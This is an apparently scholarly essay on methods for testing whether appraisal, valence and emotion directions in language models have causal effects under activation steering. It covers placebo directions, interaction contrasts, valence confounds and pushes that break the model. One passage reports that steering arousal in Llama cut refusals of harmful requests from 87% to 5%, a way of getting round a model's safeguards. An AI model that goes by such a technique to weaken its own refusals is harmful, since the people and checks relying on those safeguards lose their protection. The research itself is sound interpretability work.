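The weekday placebo doesn't show that the other two directions represent what their names suggest. *Negative controls and how to use them* (Bots, Schultze and colleagues, 2026) gives two conditions for such controls in epidemiology. The control must have no causal effect on the outcome, and it must be open to the same sources of bias as the factor of interest. Weekday meets the first condition but largely fails the second, because changing Tuesday to Thursday has no emotional content, whereas losing to a rival or failing at something you care about is upsetting. If the superiority and relevance directions both contained a general "this is upsetting" component,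 that alone could raise jealousy ratings, and weekday would still have no effect.

Separating the directions only partly removes such a component. Suppose the superiority and relevance directions are each an equal mix of a part specific to that appraisal and a shared part for "upsetting", with all three parts perpendicular. At unit length, each direction has a component of 0.71 along "upsetting". If we subtract the superiority direction's projection onto the relevance direction and rescale the result to unit length, it still has a component of 0.41 along "upsetting". A push of 15 along this separated direction would therefore move the activation about 6 units towards "upsetting". The relevance readout wouldn't change, because a decrease in the part specific to relevance would cancel the increase in "upsetting".

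The answer words are another possible bias. If the superiority direction partly encodes the answer "High" as opposed to "Low", it could also favour a high jealousy rating. Two studies of other tasks show that this is a realistic concern:

- *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) concludes that mean-difference vectors for a logical reasoning task captured a preference for one answer label.
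- *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) changed what the answer labels meant and found that part of the steering effect stayed with the original label.

*Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) guards against this problem by randomising which answer word counts as positive. Shou and Guan don't describe doing this. The weekday direction controls for the problem only if its prompt used the same two answer words, which would be unnatural in a question about Tuesday and Thursday.

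A better placebo would be a direction for something upsetting but irrelevant to jealousy, such as the protagonist having a painful toothache. If adding the toothache direction raised jealousy ratings as much as adding the superiority direction did, the effect would probably have little to do with social comparison.

Using several placebos would also help. In the task-steering experiments of *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, a random direction had a weak effect in a Qwen model (0.18, compared with 0.54 for the intended direction), but three more structured directions had effects of 0.61 to 0.67. A researcher who had tested only the random direction would have wrongly concluded that the effect was specific to the intended direction. A single null result can also be misleading because opposing biases may have cancelled out, as *Negative controls* explains.

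### Is superiority a trigger and relevance a multiplier?

Shou and Guan go further and claim that the models treat superiority as a trigger for jealousy and relevance as a multiplier of its intensity. On this account, relevance should do nothing unless the other person is superior. The rule that produced their labels has exactly this form. If $S$ and $R$ are 1 when superiority and relevance are present and 0 when they are absent, the label is

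$$J = 1 + S(1 + 3R)$$

The alternative is that the two effects simply add, so that relevance raises jealousy by the same amount whether or not the other person is superior. The two accounts are surprisingly hard to tell apart with a regression. With equal numbers of the four kinds of story, superiority raises the label by $(5+2)/2 - (1+1)/2 = 2.5$ points on average, and relevance raises it by $(5+1)/2 - (2+1)/2 = 1.5$. The *interaction contrast* measures how much more relevance matters when the other person is superior:

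$$(5 - 2) - (1 - 1) = 3$$

This would be zero if the effects were additive. The best additive model starts from the overall mean of 2.25 and adds or subtracts half of each average effect:

| Superior? | Matters? | Label | Best additive prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 5 | 4.25 |
| Yes | No | 2 | 2.75 |
| No | Yes | 1 | 1.75 |
| No | No | 1 | 0.25 |

Each prediction is wrong by 0.75, so the squared errors add up to 2.25. The squared differences between the labels and their mean add up to 10.75. The additive model therefore explains $1 - 2.25/10.75$, or 79%, of the variance, even though it leaves out the multiplier. Its predictions correlate with the labels at .89.

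So neither a good fit nor a strong correlation with the labels is evidence for a multiplier. The published regression can't test for one because it has no interaction term. A multiplier is also hard to reconcile with Shou and Guan's other claim, that jealousy is a *linear* combination of the two antecedents, because in a linear combination the effect of relevance doesn't depend on superiority.

Shou and Guan base their argument for the multiplier on how the coefficients change with depth. Through the middle and late layers, the weight of relevance grows relative to that of superiority and ends up higher or almost level. They describe this as superiority coming first and relevance then determining the intensity. But they also report that superiority had more weight in the early layers only in the Qwen models, while relevance had more weight from the start in the Llama and Gemma models.

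A larger coefficient for relevance doesn't indicate a multiplier either. Consider a general rule with an interaction:

$$J = a + bS + cR + dSR$$

With equal numbers of each kind of story, the average effect of superiority is $b + d/2$ and that of relevance is $c + d/2$. Relevance has the larger average effect only if $c$ is greater than $b$, meaning that relevance has more effect *without* superiority than superiority has without relevance. This is the opposite of what the trigger account predicts. (The comparison isn't exact, because the published regression uses noisy scores instead of the true factors, and noise in the superiority score would reduce its coefficient.)

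The steering results are mixed. In the high-jealousy stories, switching off superiority should lower the jealousy label from 5 to 1, and switching off relevance should lower it from 5 to 2. Switching off superiority did lower jealousy slightly more than switching off relevance.

The low-jealousy group contains the other three kinds of story. If they are equally common, switching on superiority should raise their labels by 0, 4 and 1 points, an average of 1.67. Switching on relevance should raise them by 3, 0 and 0, an average of 1. Yet relevance was slightly better at raising jealousy. This could be because the group has more stories with a superior rival and an unimportant area, but the filter probably removes more of these than of the other kinds, since their label is 2 and the model's ratings for them are the most likely to exceed the 2.5 cutoff.

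The human evidence is also less clear than Shou and Guan suggest. They cite *When your gain is my pain and your pain is my gain* (Takahashi, Kato and colleagues, 2009) for envy ratings that rose from 1.0 to 2.1 when the other person was superior in an irrelevant area, and to 4.0 when the area was relevant. But according to a summary in NEJM Clinician, the 19 participants compared the protagonist with only three students, and none was mediocre in a relevant area. That case would separate the two accounts, because an additive rule predicts a rating of about 2.9 and a trigger predicts about 1.0. Similarity may also have contributed to the difference between the two superior students, since only the one in the relevant area was the same sex as the protagonist. An experiment by Salovey and Rodin (1984), which Shou and Guan also cite, gives better support because it found a significant interaction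 involving relevance.

Shou and Guan could make some progress with their existing data by reporting each model's average rating for the four kinds of story before any filtering or steering, and by adding the product of the superiority and relevance scores to the regression. *Representation Engineering* (2023), which inspired their combined vignettes, calculated risk from a model's separate representations of probability and utility, and found that the result correlated with the risk it read directly from the model. Researchers could similarly test a formula for jealousy by comparing the trigger-and-multiplier version with a simple sum.

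These checks would still be correlational or depend on the wording of the stories. A causal test needs to steer the two antecedents separately and together. The best starting point is a story with neither, such as the one where the player doesn't care about baseball and Mike fails too. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) explains why. Removing one input reduces the output whether the inputs add together or are both required, but adding one input to a case with neither changes the output only if the inputs add.

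The experiment needs four runs on each story: no steering, superiority alone, relevance alone, and both. Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, use the same kind of four-run contrast to measure interactions in activation patching. Here it would be

$$I = Y_{\text{both}} - Y_{\text{superiority}} - Y_{\text{relevance}} + Y_{\text{neither}}$$

where $Y$ is the jealousy rating. An additive model gives $I = 0$, while the labelling rule gives $5 - 2 - 1 + 1 = 3$. The trigger account also predicts that relevance alone will leave the rating unchanged.

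The rating scale could create a false interaction. Suppose the model chooses only between 1 and 5, the log-odds of choosing 5 start at −4, and each push adds 3. The effects are additive in log-odds, but the average ratings would be 1.07 with no push, 2.08 with either push and 4.52 with both, giving an $I$ of about 1.4. Researchers should therefore calculate the contrast from the log-odds as well as the ratings.

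Large pushes can also produce interactions, because later layers don't respond in proportion to them. Vaidvanathan and colleagues found that interactions in GPT-2 grew roughly in line with the size of the change to a component. Repeating the four runs at several strengths would reveal any such dependence on size, and replacing relevance with weekday would show how much interaction comes just from making two pushes at once. If, after these checks, relevance still had no effect alone but a large effect alongside superiority, that would be causal evidence for the multiplier.

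## Telling an appraisal effect from a valence or emotion effect

Suppose a researcher steers along the direction for other-agency and a model's answer changes from "sadness" to "anger". According to appraisal theory, this could happen because someone else now seems responsible, and blaming someone else leads to anger. It could also happen because the other-agency direction contains part of the model's direction for anger, or some *valence*, the general quality of being positive or negative. Either overlap could change the answer even if the model never uses the appraisal.

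### How an overlap produces the effect

Let $z$ be the other-agency direction and $w$ the anger direction, both of length 1. A push of $\beta$ units along $z$ changes the anger readout by

$$\Delta(w^\top x) = \beta\, w^\top z = \beta\cos(w, z)$$

If the cosine between the responsibility and anger directions is 0.3, adding a responsibility vector of length 10 raises the anger readout by 3. The readout rises at the layer where the researcher adds the vector, before any later layer could compute anger from the change in responsibility.

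As with the 13 emotion directions in Tak and colleagues' experiment, researchers can check whether the overlap matters by applying it alone, which here means a push of 3 along the anger direction.

Valence works the same way. If the other-agency direction has a cosine of −0.4 with the positive-valence direction, a push of 10 along it lowers the valence readout by 4. That would probably make unpleasant emotions in general more likely, including anger.

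The appraisal of pleasantness can hardly be separated from valence. Pleasantness is an evaluation of an event, and valence usually describes a feeling or a text, but the two nearly always go together in a short story about someone's life. The valence explanation is a more serious problem for appraisals such as agency and predictability, which are supposed to capture more than whether something is good or bad.

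### Changing the emotion without an appraisal

The overlap explanation requires that steering a model directly towards an emotion can change its output, and there is good evidence that it can. Reichman, Avsian and Heck (2025), in *Emotions Where Art Thou*, trained a small network for each of nine emotion categories, including neutral. Each network learned to shift a model's activations to favour the word for its emotion, and training penalised large changes to the final activations. In Llama 3.1 8B, the share of English texts that the model labelled with the target emotion rose from 9% to 83% on average. Anger was the hardest target, with its share rising from 21% to 58%.

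These networks were trained without any information about appraisals. They could still have learned to change some appraisals, because they could apply any shift in a 40-dimensional space built from emotional texts.

In *Do LLMs “Feel”?*, Wang and colleagues tried to find the parts of a model that produce emotional expression. They wrote 480 short descriptions of events with positive, neutral or negative outcomes, using no emotion words, and told Llama 3.2 3B to reply to each with anger, sadness, happiness, fear, surprise and disgust in turn. They then subtracted the average activation over an event's six replies from the activation for each reply, which cancelled out most of the event's content and left a direction for each emotion.

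They ranked the feed-forward neurons by how far each one moved the activation along an emotion's direction. They also switched off each attention head and measured how much the emotion readout fell. They then combined the top neurons and heads from all layers into a "circuit" for each emotion, and added that emotion's typical activity to those components.

On new events, with no instruction to be emotional, intervening on the circuits produced the intended tone 99.65% of the time, compared with 91.22% for ordinary steering. GPT-4o-mini judged the tone, and the researchers checked its judgements. The table gives success rates in percent for Llama and for a second model, Qwen2.5 7B, for which the researchers doubled the strength of the circuit intervention.

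| Emotion | Llama, steering | Llama, circuit | Qwen, steering | Qwen, circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 93.3 | 98.1 | 0.6 | 18.3 |
| Sadness | 96.0 | 100.0 | 4.9 | 56.7 |
| Happiness | 99.6 | 99.8 | 93.3 | 86.7 |
| Fear | 96.9 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 40.6 |
| Surprise | 67.7 | 100.0 | 92.6 | 94.8 |
| Disgust | 93.8 | 100.0 | 3.7 | 100.0 |

The Llama results show how little an emotional output may depend on the event. The anger circuit produced an angry reply to 98.75% of the *positive* events, the kind where a manager praises a report or a product launch succeeds. An appraisal of the event would hardly lead there. (Llama might have started treating the good news as somehow unfair, but the judge looked only at tone.)

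The circuits also reflect more than valence. On average, circuits for different emotions shared only about 6% of their neurons, though they shared about 45% of their attention heads.

The Qwen results are much weaker, averaging 66.18% for the circuits. Wang and colleagues suggest that safety training makes Qwen resist negative emotions. The evidence for specific attention heads is also poor in this model. For five of the six emotions, switching off one random head per layer reduced the emotion readout more than switching off the top-ranked head did. Switching off the top-ranked neurons, however, reduced the readout much more than switching off random ones.

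### Emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5

The largest study of emotion directions is *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar et al., 2026), in which Anthropic researchers studied the company's own model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions. To find each emotion's direction, they averaged the model's activations over that emotion's stories and subtracted the average over all emotions. They then projected out the main patterns of variation in neutral text to remove features of general wording.

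The resulting vectors respond to more than emotion words. For example, the vectors' activity changed with the dose of painkiller a user said they had taken, while the rest of the message stayed the same.

To test whether the vectors influence behaviour, Sofroniew and colleagues gave the model pairs of activities and asked which it would prefer. The 64 activities ranged from "be trusted with something important to someone" to helping defraud elderly people. The researchers used the choices to calculate an Elo score for each activity, as is done for chess players. They then steered with the vectors on the words describing half of the activities, left the other half unsteered, and asked again.

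Steering with the "blissful" vector raised the scores of the steered activities by 212 points on average, and steering with "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity evenly matched with another would win about 77% of the time after gaining 212 points and about 15% after losing 303. Across 35 emotion vectors, the effect of steering closely tracked the correlation between each vector's activation and preference before steering (r = 0.85).

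This is good evidence that the vectors affect the model's choices, but valence could explain much of it, since bliss is pleasant and hostility is unpleasant. If all 35 vectors influenced preference only through their valence, the more positive ones would both correlate with preference and increase it, so r would still be high. Valence is prominent in these vectors, since the largest pattern of variation among all 171, which accounts for 26% of the variance, has a correlation of 0.81 with people's valence ratings. Comparing the effects of steering with two equally unpleasant emotions, such as guilt and anger, would be more informative.

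Sofroniew and colleagues also tested whose emotion the vectors track. They wrote messages where the user's emotion should differ from the tone of a good reply, such as an angry complaint that calls for a calm answer. The vectors' activity at the end of the message barely correlated with their activity just before the reply (r = 0.11). Activity just before the reply better predicted the reply's emotional content (0.87) than activity at the end of the message did (0.59). The researchers conclude that the vectors track whichever emotion matters for the current stretch of text, rather than a lasting state of the user or the assistant.

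In dialogues, they found one set of directions for the current speaker's emotions and another for the other speaker's. The two sets were nearly perpendicular, and neither was specific to the human or the assistant. So a researcher might confirm that an appraisal direction has no overlap with the direction for the current speaker's anger, yet miss a large overlap with the one for the other speaker's anger.

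### Steering valence alone

If an appraisal direction contains some valence, we need to know what valence does by itself. *Negative Before Positive* (2026) extracted a valence direction from examples of good news and added it to 50 neutral prompts at a strength of 10. The valence score rose by 4.43 in Llama 1B, 3.07 in Qwen 1.5B and 1.13 in Qwen 3B. The Llama model is about the size of the one Tak and colleagues used, so a valence effect is possible in a model that small.

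Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, separated valence from arousal, which is how intense or activated an emotion is. They started with directions for 27 emotions from the Reddit comments in GoEmotions and asked each model to rate the 27 emotion words for valence and arousal. Next they found the main patterns of variation among the emotion directions, and fitted a regression that combines these patterns to predict the ratings:

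$$\hat\beta_V = \arg\min_\beta \lVert Z\beta - y_V\rVert^2 + \lambda\lVert\beta\rVert^2$$

$Z$ contains each emotion's position on the main patterns, $y_V$ contains the valence ratings, and the last term penalizes large weights. The weights give a valence direction. The researchers found an arousal direction the same way and made it perpendicular to the valence direction.

In Llama 3.1 8B, the fitted values correlated with the valence ratings at 0.97 and with the arousal ratings at 0.87. High correlations are easy to get with only 27 emotions, so a test on 44,728 English words is more convincing. In that test, the readouts correlated with people's ratings at 0.71 for valence but only 0.23 for arousal.

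Sun and colleagues then steered Llama at every layer while it answered 130 neutral prompts, and a separate model scored the answers on scales from 1 to 5. Steering towards positive valence raised the valence of the answers by up to 0.75 points, and steering towards negative valence lowered it by 0.73. Steering towards higher arousal raised arousal by 0.50 points and had little effect on valence.

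The separation did not work equally well in both directions. Pushing valence up also raised arousal by 0.49, about as much as pushing arousal directly did, and pushing valence down raised arousal by 0.22. Sun and colleagues point out that people also rate strongly positive or negative language as more intense. An appraisal push that makes events seem worse could therefore favour anger over sadness just by making the language more intense.

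They also found that raising arousal cut refusals of harmful requests from 87% to 5%, while steering along nine random directions had little effect. Their explanation is that words typical of refusals, such as "sorry", differ in valence and arousal from words typical of compliance, such as "sure", so steering changes how likely the model is to produce them. Something similar could happen in emotion inference. "Joy" is a positive word, so steering toward positive valence might raise its score even if the model's interpretation of the story stayed the same.

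### Valence that leaves no trace in the text

Steering a model changes the text it writes, and that text can influence its later answers. Berg and Kaiser (2026) designed an experiment to exclude this influence in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*. They made a valence direction from passages about four positive states (contentment, flow, relief and serenity) and four negative ones (distress, frustration, weariness and dread).

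Without steering, each model wrote six short descriptions of each of two imaginary places with meaningless names, such as "Zone W6" and "Zone H0". The model then reread the finished conversation, and the researchers added the valence direction only during the passages about one zone. Finally, they switched steering off and asked which zone the model would choose to continue in.

The visible text was the same in every condition, and only the model's *cache* differed. The cache stores the results of processing earlier tokens, which later tokens can access through attention. Berg and Kaiser measured the effect as a change in the log-odds of choosing the steered zone. In one conversation, positive steering raised the odds from about 6:1 to about 34:1.

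Five of the seven models increasingly preferred the steered zone as the steering became more positive. The exceptions were Qwen3 32B and Gemma 3 27B. Asking which zone to *avoid* reversed the effect, so steering did not simply make the zone's name more likely. When Berg and Kaiser combined the two questions, the valence direction had a larger effect than any of 24 random directions in all seven models.

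In the five models that showed the main effect, pushing along directions for indoor versus outdoor, large versus small, and fast versus slow had smaller effects than pushing the same distance along the valence direction.

Valence passed these strong controls, so an appraisal direction that contained enough valence might pass them too. Even if an appraisal direction has a larger effect on the same text than random directions and an emotionally neutral concept, such as Shou and Guan's weekday, that doesn't show that the effect comes from the appraisal.

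Berg and Kaiser also tested whose experience the steering changed. In another version, the conversation described visits by someone called Maya instead of by the model. Steering her visits changed the model's own choice about as much as steering its own visits had, with ratios of 1.08, 1.01 and 0.99 in the three models tested. When both visitors appeared in the same conversation, steering also changed the model's prediction for Sam, who had been to neither zone. The valence seems to have attached mainly to the place, whereas an appraisal belongs to a particular person. If a goal is good for the scorer and bad for the goalkeeper, steering pleasantness for the scorer should not change the goalkeeper's emotion, but steering general valence might change both players' emotions.

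### Dominance and the appraisal of control

*Dominance*, the third dimension in many models of emotion, is the sense of control that goes with an emotional state, and it is the affective dimension closest to an appraisal. In *How Emotion Shapes the Behavior of LLMs and Agents*, the researchers steered dominance in Qwen3 8B with a method called E-STEER. They gave the model the same task with different emotion labels, found the sparse autoencoder features whose activity changed most, and steered along those features at layer 17.

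A moderate increase in dominance raised the success rate of a multi-step agent by 28.0% relative to the neutral setting, and a larger increase reduced the measured risk of unsafe output by 68.3% on average. The reduction in risk may come partly from more refusals, because high dominance also produced more generic "I cannot answer" replies. In a check on logical reasoning, replacing the chosen features with random ones reduced the variation in performance by 70.9%.

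However, the experiment measured task performance, text quality and safety. It didn't test whether more dominance changes the emotion Qwen attributes to a person. The features also came from changing emotion labels, so the dominance direction may contain quite a lot of emotion.

Even a clean dominance direction might not match the appraisal of control. Someone who feels guilty often had full control over what happened but now feels small and powerless. In crowd-enVENT, the events people described for guilt averaged 3.3 for own control, compared with 1.9 for sadness. An easy test would be to raise the direction in a sad story, which should make guilt more likely if the direction represents control over the event, but should probably make it less likely if the direction represents feeling powerful.

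Reichman and colleagues found a possible dominance axis without looking for one. The second most important pattern in their emotion space had fear and sadness at one end and happiness and surprise at the other, which they interpret as low and high control. But these emotions also differ in valence, and they base this interpretation only on the emotions' order along the axis.

### How general is this geometry?

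Two replications suggest that valence is a major part of emotion representations in models from developers other than Anthropic. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, 2026) repeated Anthropic's extraction method on the base version of Gemma 2 27B, which has not been trained as an assistant. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (van der Ben, Baur and colleagues, 2026) used Apertus 8B and Gemma 4 E4B. The table shows how well the two main patterns among the emotion vectors match people's ratings.

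| Model | Stories per emotion | First pattern and valence | Second pattern and arousal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1,200 | .81 | .66 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 1,200 | .72 | .67 |
| Apertus 8B | 9 | .76 | .45 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 9 | .83 | .41 |

The rows are not strictly comparable because the figures for the last two models come from the best layer and the better of two sets of stories, and the human ratings come from a different source.

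Valence appears strongly in all four models, so an appraisal direction extracted from emotional text could easily pick up some of it. Arousal is less reliable. Its correlation stayed at or below about .21 in both smaller models when Apertus had written the stories. In Gemma 2, the arousal pattern appeared clearly only with all 171 emotions and in later layers, so Hollowell does not count it as replicated. With random sets of 27 emotions, the number Sun and colleagues used, arousal usually no longer ranked second, which is probably why they needed a regression to find it.

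Part of the valence pattern is present before Gemma 2 processes any context. The correlation with valence is already .48 in the input vectors for individual tokens. A direction can therefore reflect some valence from word choice alone.

Van der Ben and colleagues also found that the valence direction changes from layer to layer. In Apertus it was hard to find in the first half of the network, whereas in Gemma 4 it was clearest before the middle and then faded. Researchers measuring the valence in an appraisal direction at layer 9 should therefore estimate the valence direction at layer 9 too. The replications tested how general the geometry is, but neither included steering, so they didn't test whether its effects generalize.

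### Comparing emotions with the same valence

Anger, guilt and sadness are all unpleasant, so a push towards negative valence should tend to make all of them more common. Appraisal theory predicts that other-agency will affect them differently. The best published evidence that an appraisal effect is more than a valence effect comes from Tak and colleagues. They found that lowering pleasantness favoured all three emotions, while raising other-agency favoured anger and lowering it favoured guilt. Their method also subtracts the directions of the other appraisals, so the other-agency push should have left the pleasantness readout at layer 9 unchanged.

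It's not conclusive, because anger and guilt are not equally unpleasant. In crowd-enVENT, anger averages 1.2 for pleasantness and guilt 1.6. If the other-agency direction still contained some negative valence that the pleasantness probe did not capture, lowering other-agency would make an event seem less unpleasant. That could favour guilt over anger, the same shift appraisal theory predicts.

Anger and sadness are a better pair, since both average 1.2. For self-agency, researchers could use pride and joy, which average 4.5 and 4.7.

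Shou and Guan's experiment measured only jealousy, so we can't tell whether adding superiority would have raised ratings of sadness or anger just as much.

Comparing emotions of the same valence also doesn't rule out an overlap between the appraisal direction and the emotions themselves. If the other-agency direction contains a little anger and a little of the opposite of guilt, pushing along it either way will produce the pattern Tak and colleagues found.

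### Matching the change in valence

Another approach is to compare the appraisal push with a valence push that makes the event seem equally unpleasant. In the earlier example, a push of 10 along other-agency lowered the valence readout by 4, so the matched control is a push of 4 towards negative valence. If both pushes turn a similar number of sadness answers into anger, valence is enough to explain the change. If only the other-agency push does so, something besides valence is responsible.

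The other-agency push and the control may match in valence at the steered layer but differ at later layers. These layers could represent an event as worse because someone caused it on purpose, which would lower valence further after the other-agency push than after the control. Researchers can measure valence at several later layers and adjust the control until the two pushes match there too. They should also check arousal, because of the side effects that Sun and colleagues found.

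Human raters can judge whether an appraisal push and a valence push give generated text the same valence. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (Choi and Weber, 2026) describes a suitable design, in which raters judge the valence of text that a steered model produces from a prompt with almost no content, so any emotion in the text should come from the steering. If the two pushes received equal ratings, the specific emotions in their texts could then be compared.

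None of the appraisal experiments matched their interventions in this way. Shou and Guan used the same push length for superiority, relevance and weekday, but pushes of equal length can change valence by very different amounts.

### Removing the emotion and valence directions

The most direct test is to remove the valence and emotion directions from the appraisal direction $v_a$ and steer again with what remains. Let the columns of the matrix $W$ be the directions for valence, all the emotions, and the other appraisals to hold fixed. The remaining direction is $(I - P_W)\,v_a$, where $P_W$ projects onto the span of those columns. Tak and colleagues used the same projection with fewer directions in the matrix. It's best to remove all the directions in one step, because subtracting the emotions afterwards can bring back an overlap with another appraisal.

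When the overlap is small, removing it shortens the direction only slightly. If other-agency has a cosine of 0.3 with anger and no overlap with anything else in $W$, the cleaned direction keeps $\sqrt{1-0.3^2}$, or 95%, of its length. Once it is rescaled to unit length, a push of 10 along it still raises the other-agency readout by 9.5 and leaves the anger readout unchanged. If anger answers still became more common, the overlap with anger could not explain all of the effect.

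Such a result would be persuasive only if the researchers had removed the right directions. Removing only the probe weights is not enough, because Sadeghi and Becker found that the best direction for reading a concept is not the best one for steering it. An appraisal direction could leave the anger readout unchanged and still push the model towards anger. Removing both the probe weights and the mean-difference direction for each emotion would be safer. The emotion directions should also come from the same layer and token position as the appraisal direction, and concern the same person.

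No published appraisal experiment has passed this test. Tak and colleagues removed each appraisal's overlap with other appraisals, but not with emotions. Shou and Guan removed the overlap among superiority, relevance and weekday, but left in any overlap with jealousy or general valence.

### If the effect disappears

If steering along the cleaned direction has no effect on the emotion, the projection may have removed the part of the direction that the model uses, as can also happen when two appraisals overlap.

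Imagine a model that really does use appraisals. It represents pleasantness along $p$ and other-agency along $o$, two perpendicular directions of length 1. Angry stories are unpleasant and high in other-agency, while guilty stories are unpleasant and low in it. A researcher who averages activations over these stories will get emotion directions like

$$w_{\text{anger}} = \frac{-p+o}{\sqrt2}, \qquad w_{\text{guilt}} = \frac{-p-o}{\sqrt2}$$

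The anger and guilt directions differ by $\sqrt2\,o$, a multiple of the other-agency direction $o$. Removing both emotions from $o$ therefore leaves nothing to steer with, even though other-agency makes this model choose anger over guilt. Removing only the valence direction $p$ would have left $o$ intact, so removing valence is less risky than removing a whole set of emotions.

Real emotion directions probably contain appraisals too. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the "guilty" vector makes the token "blamed" more likely and the "proud" vector makes it less likely. Valence directions have the same problem. One of Berg and Kaiser's passages for frustration describes a login page that keeps rejecting a password, so their valence direction may include the appraisal that something is blocking a goal.

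A null result would be more informative if the appraisal direction still predicted people's appraisal ratings on new events after the emotion directions were removed from it. If it no longer did, the experiment would not have tested the appraisal. Removing the same number of random directions instead would show whether the loss was specific to removing the emotion directions.

Researchers could also estimate emotion directions that contain less of the appraisal by comparing stories with different emotions but the same appraisal ratings. For example, the writer of the knife story felt fear, but many angry writers probably gave similar appraisal ratings. The average difference between anger and fear stories with matching ratings should contain little pleasantness or other-agency. Removing that difference from the other-agency direction would take out some of the anger but leave most of the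 appraisal.

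## Checking whether the intervention itself can be trusted

Adding a direction labelled "other-agency" to a model's activations may not make the model treat someone else as responsible. Psychologists have the same problem when they try to change how people see an event, so they often include a *manipulation check*, a question that measures whether the change happened. After raising other-agency, researchers can likewise ask the model who caused the event, or use a separate probe to measure other-agency a few layers later. If neither measure changes, the appraisal is unlikely to have caused the shift from "sadness" to "anger".

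A push that passes this check can still give misleading results. It may overlap with valence or emotion directions, disrupt the model, or change the answer through a mechanism the model doesn't normally use.

### Pushes that are too strong

The later layers of a model learned to process the activations that the earlier layers normally produce. A large enough intervention creates activations unlike any of these, and the resulting output may have little to do with the intended concept.

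The steering experiment in *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* shows how a breakdown can look like a success. Choi and Weber told Llama 3 70B Instruct to write one sentence and pushed its activations towards joy or anger with the same strength at three of its 80 layers. Three people then rated 80 sentences from 1 to 10 without knowing which push had produced each one.

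The joy sentences averaged 7.29 for valence and 8.45 for coherence. The anger sentences averaged 1.08 for valence, so the push clearly made the text negative, but they averaged only 2.43 for coherence. About half of their words were not recognisable English, and roughly 40% of the recognisable ones were swear words. Judged by valence alone, the anger push would seem to have worked extremely well.

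Choi and Weber suggest that the anger push moved the activations into regions the model had never encountered, though they didn't measure this. They also suggest that safety training may have made negative emotions harder to reach. When they went through neutral instead, which should have stayed closer to normal activations, the share of recognisable words rose from 46% to 53%, but the raters found the sentences no more coherent.

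A forced choice would hide this kind of breakdown. In Tak and colleagues' experiment, one of the 13 emotion labels always scores highest, even if the model would have produced nonsense when answering freely. Measuring the total probability that the model gives to the 13 labels would help reveal the problem. If a push cuts this total from 20% to 0.1%, the top label is no longer a reliable sign of how the model would answer.

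### Scaling a push to the model

Activations differ in length between layers and models, so researchers can make pushes comparable by setting the strength as a fraction $s$ of the activation's length:

$$h \leftarrow h + s\,\lVert h\rVert\,\hat v$$

Here $\hat v$ is the steering direction, rescaled to length 1. Jeong (2026), in *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models*, used this method in nine models with 124 million to 3 billion parameters. The fractions were 0.02 to 0.03 in the main tests, and Jeong steered at every layer. In a model with 28 layers, pushes of 2% at each layer could add up to about half the length of the residual stream.

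Even with this scaling, steering towards happiness raised the happiness readout by 16 in the base version of Llama 3.2 3B and by 7,591 in the base version of Gemma 3 1B. Jeong attributes much of the difference to the geometry of Gemma's activations, which point in nearly the same direction whatever the text. The average cosine between activations for unrelated neutral sentences is 0.988 in Gemma and 0.686 in Llama. Activation length probably contributes too, because 2% of a long activation is larger than 2% of a short one. The raw figures are therefore not evidence that Gemma represents happiness more strongly than Llama.

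Scaling by length still doesn't show whether a push stays within the normal range. For that, researchers can compare it with how much ordinary stories vary along the same direction:

$$k = \frac{\beta}{\operatorname{sd}(\hat z^\top x)}$$

The denominator is the standard deviation of the activations $x$ along the steering direction $\hat z$. A push with $k = 2$ would move an average story to a level that some real stories reach, while $k = 20$ would move it far beyond any real story.

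This matters especially after orthogonalisation, which can leave a direction along which activations hardly vary. In the earlier two-dimensional example, pleasantness and goal support have a cosine of 0.95. Suppose ordinary stories have a standard deviation of 5 along the line midway between the two directions and 0.5 at right angles to it. A push of 4 along the original pleasantness direction is 0.8 standard deviations for that direction. The same push along what remains after subtracting goal support is 4.3 standard deviations for the remaining direction, more than almost any real story would produce.

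### Finding the point of breakdown

A dose curve shows how the output changes as steering gets stronger. When Jeong steered GPT-2 from aggressive towards calm text, a classifier's probability for anger fell from 0.945 to 0.041 between strengths of 0.01 and 0.02. A researcher who tested only one strength could have concluded either that the direction did nothing or that it worked almost perfectly.

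Jeong also measured *perplexity*, which is high when a language model assigns low probability to a text. The table shows the results for five base models.

| Model | Perplexity at strength 0.005 | Perplexity at strength 0.05 | Jeong's description of the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 29.8 | 52.1 | Coherent |
| Gemma 2 2B | 29.8 | 5.0 | Coherent |
| Gemma 3 1B | 39.8 | 25.1 | Repeated words |
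| Llama 3.2 3B | 14.9 | 1,869.8 | Incoherent |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 78.8 | 958.8 | Incoherent, with some Chinese |

High perplexity is a good warning sign, but text with low perplexity can still be bad. Gemma 3's perplexity fell when its output lapsed into repetitions such as "contentment contentment", which are very easy to predict. It fell even further in Gemma 2, whose output Jeong describes as coherent, so someone has to read the texts as well.

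### Directions that work through a dormant pathway

A modest push can also produce the expected answer by an unusual route. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, described this problem for a selective kind of activation patching, which replaces only the part of an activation that lies along one direction $v$ of length 1. If $h$ is the activation for the target story and $h'$ the one for the source story, the patched activation is

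$$h_{\text{new}} = h + (v^\top h' - v^\top h)\,v$$

Their example is a tiny network that takes in a number $x$ and computes three hidden values, $(x, 0, x)$. It multiplies these by 0, 2 and 1 and adds the results, so the output always equals $x$. The first hidden value is *disconnected*, because the network multiplies it by zero. The second is *dormant*, meaning that it could affect the output but is zero for every input. Only the third carries $x$ to the output.

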